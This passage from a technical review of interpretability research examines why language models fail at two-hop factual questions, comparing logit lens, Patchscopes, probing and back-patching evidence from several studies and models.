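| The lens can't read the entity | Copy the hidden state into another question | The new answer fits the copied entity |
| The entity is at another token | Block or replace one token's states at a time | The answer depends on a token that nobody decoded |
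| The model took a shortcut | Replace the bridge entity's representation | The answer stays the same |
| The entity came too late | Supply it at an earlier layer | A wrong answer becomes right |

More than one explanation can apply to the same prompt. For example, a model may have a direct link to the answer and also represent the bridge entity in a form the lens can't decode.

### Facts the model does not recall

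Some first hops fail because the model doesn't know the fact. *Layer-Order Inversion* checked for this in MQuAKE, a benchmark of questions with two to four hops. Llama 3 8B failed 721 two-hop questions, and for 301 of these (42%) it also got at least one component fact wrong. For the older GPT-J, the share was 65%. Patchscopes found the first bridge entity much less often when a component fact was missing.

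A correct one-hop answer shows that a model has stored a fact, but the model may still fail to recall it inside a longer question. In Shi's questions about authors, the logit lens usually showed the author's name where it was the next word, but almost never at the end of the description. The lens is biased toward words the model is about to output, so this doesn't prove that the model failed to recall the author in the two-hop prompt.

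Shi tested whether the model could use the author if it was given one. Shi took the model's hidden state after it read the author's name in a neutral sentence, and used it to replace the hidden state at the end of the description, after layer 8. Accuracy on the two-hop questions rose from 27% to 39%. So on at least 12% of the questions, the model could make the second hop but had lacked the author in a usable form. The lens could not have identified these questions, because the author was outside the top ten in almost every case, whether or not the model answered correctly.

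The insertion doesn't reveal what was wrong with the original state. The state may have contained no information about the author, or it may have represented the author in a form that the second hop couldn't use. Replacing it would fix either problem. The 61% of questions that remained wrong are also ambiguous, since the model may not know where many of these authors died.

If the model always represented authors in the same wrong form, one linear map should be able to correct the error. Shi fitted such a map on half of the authors and applied it to the other half, but accuracy was 23% to 27%, no better than before. This makes a uniform distortion that a linear map could undo unlikely. The tuned lens also applies one map per layer to every prompt, so it probably would not have helped either.

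Retraining gives better evidence that the form matters. Shi retrained Qwen2.5-7B on facts it already knew, adding a loss that pulled the model's state at the end of a description toward its state when it reads the entity's name. On 203 questions for which the model knew both hops, with second relations that the training had not covered, accuracy rose from 75% to 89%. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same sentences lowered it to 57%. The retraining added no new facts, so some of the original failures must have come from how the model represented the bridge entity.

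In a similar experiment, Shi fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on a changed fact, such as a person's new citizenship. The model could then state the fact but correctly answered only 21% to 28% of the two-hop questions that depended on it. Inserting the model's own representation of the new entity raised this to about 55%. As a control, inserting the old entity or an unrelated one gave at most 20%, so the improvement depended on which entity was inserted.

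### Entities the lens can't read

To show that a hidden state contains a bridge entity that a lens fails to reveal, researchers need a second method that finds the entity in the same state. Biran and colleagues used Patchscopes. They took the hidden state at "Imagine" in the prompt "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is" and inserted it at the placeholder that ends a second prompt, after descriptions of Syria, Leonardo DiCaprio and Samsung. If the state represents John Lennon, the model should continue with his name and a short description.

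Inserting hidden states from early layers often revealed the bridge entity, even though applying the unembedding matrix to those states did not place it among the top words. States from late layers revealed it almost only when inserted after the final layer, which is nearly the same as using the logit lens. The logit lens alone would therefore have missed most of the early evidence.

However, Patchscopes can make a first hop look complete too early. The model keeps processing the inserted state, so it may derive "John Lennon" from a state that contains only the song and the word "performer". A single correct continuation also counts as success, and a 32-layer model produces about 3,000 continuations per prompt when every source layer is combined with every target layer and each combination is sampled three times.

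In *How does Transformer Learn Implicit Reasoning?*, Ye, Yao and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-layer model from scratch on invented facts and compared two ways of reading the bridge entity from the state after layer 5. The first was to apply the logit lens. The second was to insert the state into a random other question, run the remaining three layers and check what the model predicted. For facts that the model had seen only on their own, the logit lens recovered the bridge entity in 81.3% of cases at an intermediate stage of training, and the second method recovered it in 98.6%. In about one case in six, the lens missed an entity that the remaining layers could still decode.

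Their results also show that readability is weak evidence of use. For facts that appeared in two-hop training questions, the logit lens already found the bridge entity in 92.1% of cases while the model could still answer only questions it had memorized. This figure is so high partly because each invented fact consists of an entity, a relation and an answer, which makes the bridge entity a correct next word at the first relation's token.

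Ye and colleagues therefore developed a test that doesn't depend on names, called cross-query semantic patching. In terms of the Dallas example, a researcher would

1. take the hidden state that should represent Texas from the question about the capital of the state containing Dallas,
2. insert it into a question about the largest city of the state containing Miami, and
3. check whether the model answers "Houston".

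"Houston" is not the answer to either original question, so the model could not get it from a hidden state that contained only a memorized "Austin". The test almost never succeeded during memorization but worked later in training, mainly at the first relation's token in the middle layers. In English, if "capital" comes before "Dallas", the copied state may also contain the request for a capital. A prompt that starts with the description would avoid this.

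Trained probes can also find an entity that a lens misses. A probe is a small classifier that learns to predict the entity from a hidden state, so the entity doesn't have to be in a form suited to output. In *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, Yao, Du and colleagues (2025) trained a small GPT-2 model on invented people and four-hop questions, such as who is the instructor of someone's teacher's advisor's instructor. They trained linear probes for every layer, token and hop. With 100 possible entities per hop, guessing would be right 1% of the time, but the probes could identify every entity in the chain at the last token.

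A probe can pick up information that the model ignores, so Yao and colleagues added an intervention. They chose pairs of questions that differed in only one entity of the chain, copied the last token's state from one question to the other at a single layer, and measured how much the correct answer's probability fell. Changing the first-hop entity had the largest effect in the first layer. The second-hop entity mattered mainly in the second and third layers, and later hops in deeper layers. This is strong evidence that the model used the entities in order. Yao and colleagues compared probes with interventions, so their results don't show how many of these entities a lens would have missed.

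### Entities at another token

The same experiment shows how easily a researcher could read the wrong token. The questions ended with the starting person's name, a question mark and "Answer:", followed by a space. The probes had low accuracy at the name and at the tokens right after it. They found all the entities only at the final space, and interventions on earlier tokens had no effect. In this model, a researcher who read the end of the description, as Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues did, would have mistaken a successful first hop for a failure.

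Gemma-3-4B-it does the opposite on the Dallas prompt, where it uses the state stored at "Dallas" and makes little use of the readable copy at the last token. The token whose state the model uses can therefore differ between models, and only an intervention can identify it.

How late the first hop appears also depends on which token is examined. In questions that LLaMA 2 13B answered correctly, Biran and colleagues first decoded the bridge entity at layer 7.7 on average from the last token of the starting entity, but at layer 18.2 from the last token of the prompt. The later layer probably reflects when attention moved the bridge entity to the end of the prompt, not when the model first identified it.

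Shi tested how much models depend on the last token of the description by preventing later tokens from attending to it from a chosen layer upward. Even when the block began in an early layer, the three models lost only 40% to 48% of their correct answers. The remaining correct answers did not require direct access to this token, where researchers often look for the bridge. Other tokens of the description may have carried the necessary information, or the models may have guessed from the rest of the question. Blocking the description's other tokens one at a time would help distinguish these possibilities.

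### Shortcuts, and answers that appear first

Researchers still sometimes take a missing bridge entity as a sign of a shortcut. In *Making LLMs Say What They Think*, Hong, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) compared three models' written reasoning with their hidden states on questions from TwoHopFact, the dataset from the first large logit-lens study. They trained probes on one-hop questions and applied them at the last token of the starting entity, both in the question and in the first step of the written reasoning. They used the tuned lens as a second method.

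In 32% to 54% of questions, depending on the model, the written reasoning named a bridge entity that the probe did not find. Hong and colleagues take this to suggest that the models reached the answer by a shortcut. But a model that names a bridge entity has produced it somehow, and the probe examined only one kind of token. Many of the answers were also wrong. Gemma 2 9B named a bridge entity that the probe missed on 54.3% of the questions but answered only 32.9% correctly, so at least 21% of the questions had both a mismatch and a wrong answer. A shortcut can also lead to a wrong answer, but these cases look the same as ordinary failures.

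A simple behavioral check is to replace the starting entity with one that leads to a different bridge. When Shi did this, Qwen2.5-7B still gave the original answer on 7.9% of questions, probably because it was giving a popular answer regardless of the starting entity. This check doesn't detect a direct link from Dallas to Austin, however, because replacing Dallas would change that answer too.

The order in which words become readable can also wrongly suggest a shortcut. On the world prompts of Zahedi and colleagues, the capital was usually readable as early as the country, but the model still used the country. They measured the order at the last token, where the copy of the country had little effect on the answer.

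*Layer-Order Inversion* found answers that were decodable at earlier layers than the first bridge entity, even when the two were read at different tokens. It used Patchscopes to look for the bridge at the starting entity and for the answer at the last token. The table shows the average first layer at which each was decodable, for questions the models answered correctly.

| Model and question | First bridge entity | Final answer |
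|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, two hops | 4.6 | 10.1 |
| Llama 3 8B, four hops | 5.6 | 4.2 |
| GPT-J, two hops | 4.4 | 8.4 |
| GPT-J, four hops | 5.4 | 9.5 |

In two-hop questions, the bridge entity appears before the answer on average, as expected. But in Llama 3 8B, the answer appeared first in 37% of the two-hop questions for which both entities were decodable. This share rose to 46% for three-hop questions and 70% for four-hop questions.

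To explain these results, the paper proposes that models recall facts broadly and then select from them. In this account, early MLP layers recall many associated facts at once, both at the starting entity and at later tokens, where the context already makes some answers likely. Attention in deeper layers then extracts the relevant facts. Such a model could begin recalling possible answers before finishing the first hop, so a late bridge entity would not mean that the first hop had failed.

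The account is plausible, but the evidence for it is mixed. Filtering out the noisiest continuations shrank the gap for four-hop questions in Llama 3 8B from 1.4 layers to 0.2 or 0.8, depending on the filter. To test whether the early answers matter, the paper also replaced early states at the last few tokens with corrupted ones. This lowered the correct answer's probability much more in GPT-J than in Llama 3 8B, even though Llama 3 8B showed the clearest reversal.

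The order in which the bridge entity and the answer appear is more informative when researchers control the training data. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* applied the logit lens to a small model at several stages of training. During memorization, the answer became likely while the bridge entity was still unclear, so the model was probably recalling whole two-hop answers. Once the model could answer new combinations, the bridge entity was readable by layer 5 and the answer began to rise at layer 6.

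The paper confirmed the change by replacing the state for the bridge entity with the state for the same entity from a different fact. Early in training, this usually made the model lose the correct answer. Later, the model kept the correct answer more often, and this rate rose together with accuracy on new questions. The order alone would have been weaker evidence, especially since Ye and colleagues found a readable bridge during memorization in a very similar model.

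### First hops that come too late

A transformer runs its layers once, from bottom to top. If it identifies John Lennon only after the layers that could retrieve his spouse, it may fail even though its weights store both facts. Biran and colleagues tested this explanation on questions where a model answered each hop correctly on its own but got the two-hop question wrong.

Their test, back-patching, gives the model a second chance to use what it has computed:

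1. Run the question and save the hidden state at one token after a later layer, such as layer 15.
2. Run the same question again, but insert the saved state at the same token after an earlier layer, such as layer 5.
3. Let the remaining layers run and check the answer.

In this example, a state the model has already processed goes through ten extra layers. Biran and colleagues tried every pair of layers and counted a question as fixed if any pair gave the correct answer. The table also shows how often and how early Patchscopes found the bridge entity at the last token of the starting entity.

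| Model | Bridge found, correct / failed questions | Average first layer, correct / failed questions | Failures fixed, starting entity | Failures fixed, last token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 7B | 56% / 41% | 8.9 / 9.1 | 41% | 42% |
| LLaMA 2 13B | 49% / 48% | 7.7 / 7.4 | 32% | 36% |
| LLaMA 3 8B | 46% / 46% | 8.9 / 11.9 | 39% | 47% |
| LLaMA 3 70B | 63% / 57% | 27.1 / 29.2 | 57% | 58% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 75% / 78% | 5.4 / 4.9 | 66% | 56% |
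| Pythia 12B | 73% / 61% | 5.0 / 6.3 | 63% | 62% |

The bridge entity was often detected in questions the models got wrong, so many of these errors were not first-hop failures. It was also undetected in 25% to 54% of the questions the models answered correctly, even after Biran and colleagues had filtered out likely shortcuts. Not detecting the bridge entity is therefore weak evidence that the first hop failed, even with a method that can find entities in early layers.

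The evidence for lateness is less consistent. The bridge appeared later in failed questions in four of the six models, though in one of these, LLaMA 2 7B, the difference was only 0.2 layers. In the other two models it appeared slightly earlier. Back-patching the starting entity worked best in Pythia 6.9B, which showed no delay, and worked on only 39% of failures in LLaMA 3 8B, which had the longest delay. If lateness explained most failures, we would expect back-patching to work better in models with longer delays.

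Trying every pair of layers also makes accidental success more likely. A 32-layer model has about 500 pairs. If each had an independent 0.1% chance of producing the right answer by accident, 39% of failures would appear fixed. Neighboring pairs give similar results, so the real accidental rate should be lower, but the success rates still need a baseline from back-patching irrelevant states. The successful pairs followed a pattern. At the starting entity, for example, inserting a state into a high layer never worked, as expected if the second hop takes several more layers. But changes to high layers also have fewer chances to alter the answer by accident.

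*Layer-Order Inversion* offers another interpretation of back-patching. Inserting a more developed state into an early layer may help the model recall possible answers there, whether or not the bridge entity appeared too late. Back-patching therefore shows that the model had enough information to answer, but not why it failed.

Supplying the correct entity at different layers is a more direct test of timing. Shi did this with Qwen2.5-7B on prompts where it otherwise got the second hop right 6% of the time. Inserting the entity's representation at layers 2 to 10 of 28 raised accuracy to as much as 20%, compared with 34% when the prompt named the entity. Inserting it at late layers hardly helped. In a smaller model that Shi had taught an invented relation, inserting the entity at layers 8 to 16 raised accuracy from 10% to 80%, but inserting it at layer 24 or later never raised accuracy above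 17%. An entity can therefore arrive too late to be useful, although these experiments don't show how often that happens when a model identifies the entity itself.

*Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* helps explain why a late entity is less useful. Its small model learned individual facts almost perfectly, but failed on two-hop questions whose second fact had appeared in training only as a standalone fact. According to the paper, the lower layers had learned to look up such a fact from an entity's name, while the upper layers, which receive the bridge entity, had learned only to output the result. When the upper and lower layers shared parameters, accuracy on questions where only the second fact had been trained this way rose from almost zero to as much as 97%. The original model had formed a clear representation of the bridge entity by layer 5, so a lens would have shown a successful first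 hop. The entity arrived too late only because the layers above had no usable copy of the second fact.

A bridge entity appears too late only if the later layers can no longer use it. In Gemma-3-4B-it, the logit lens typically did not show the U.S. state at the city token until layer 22 of 34, but replacing the hidden state at "Dallas" two layers after that could still change the answer.
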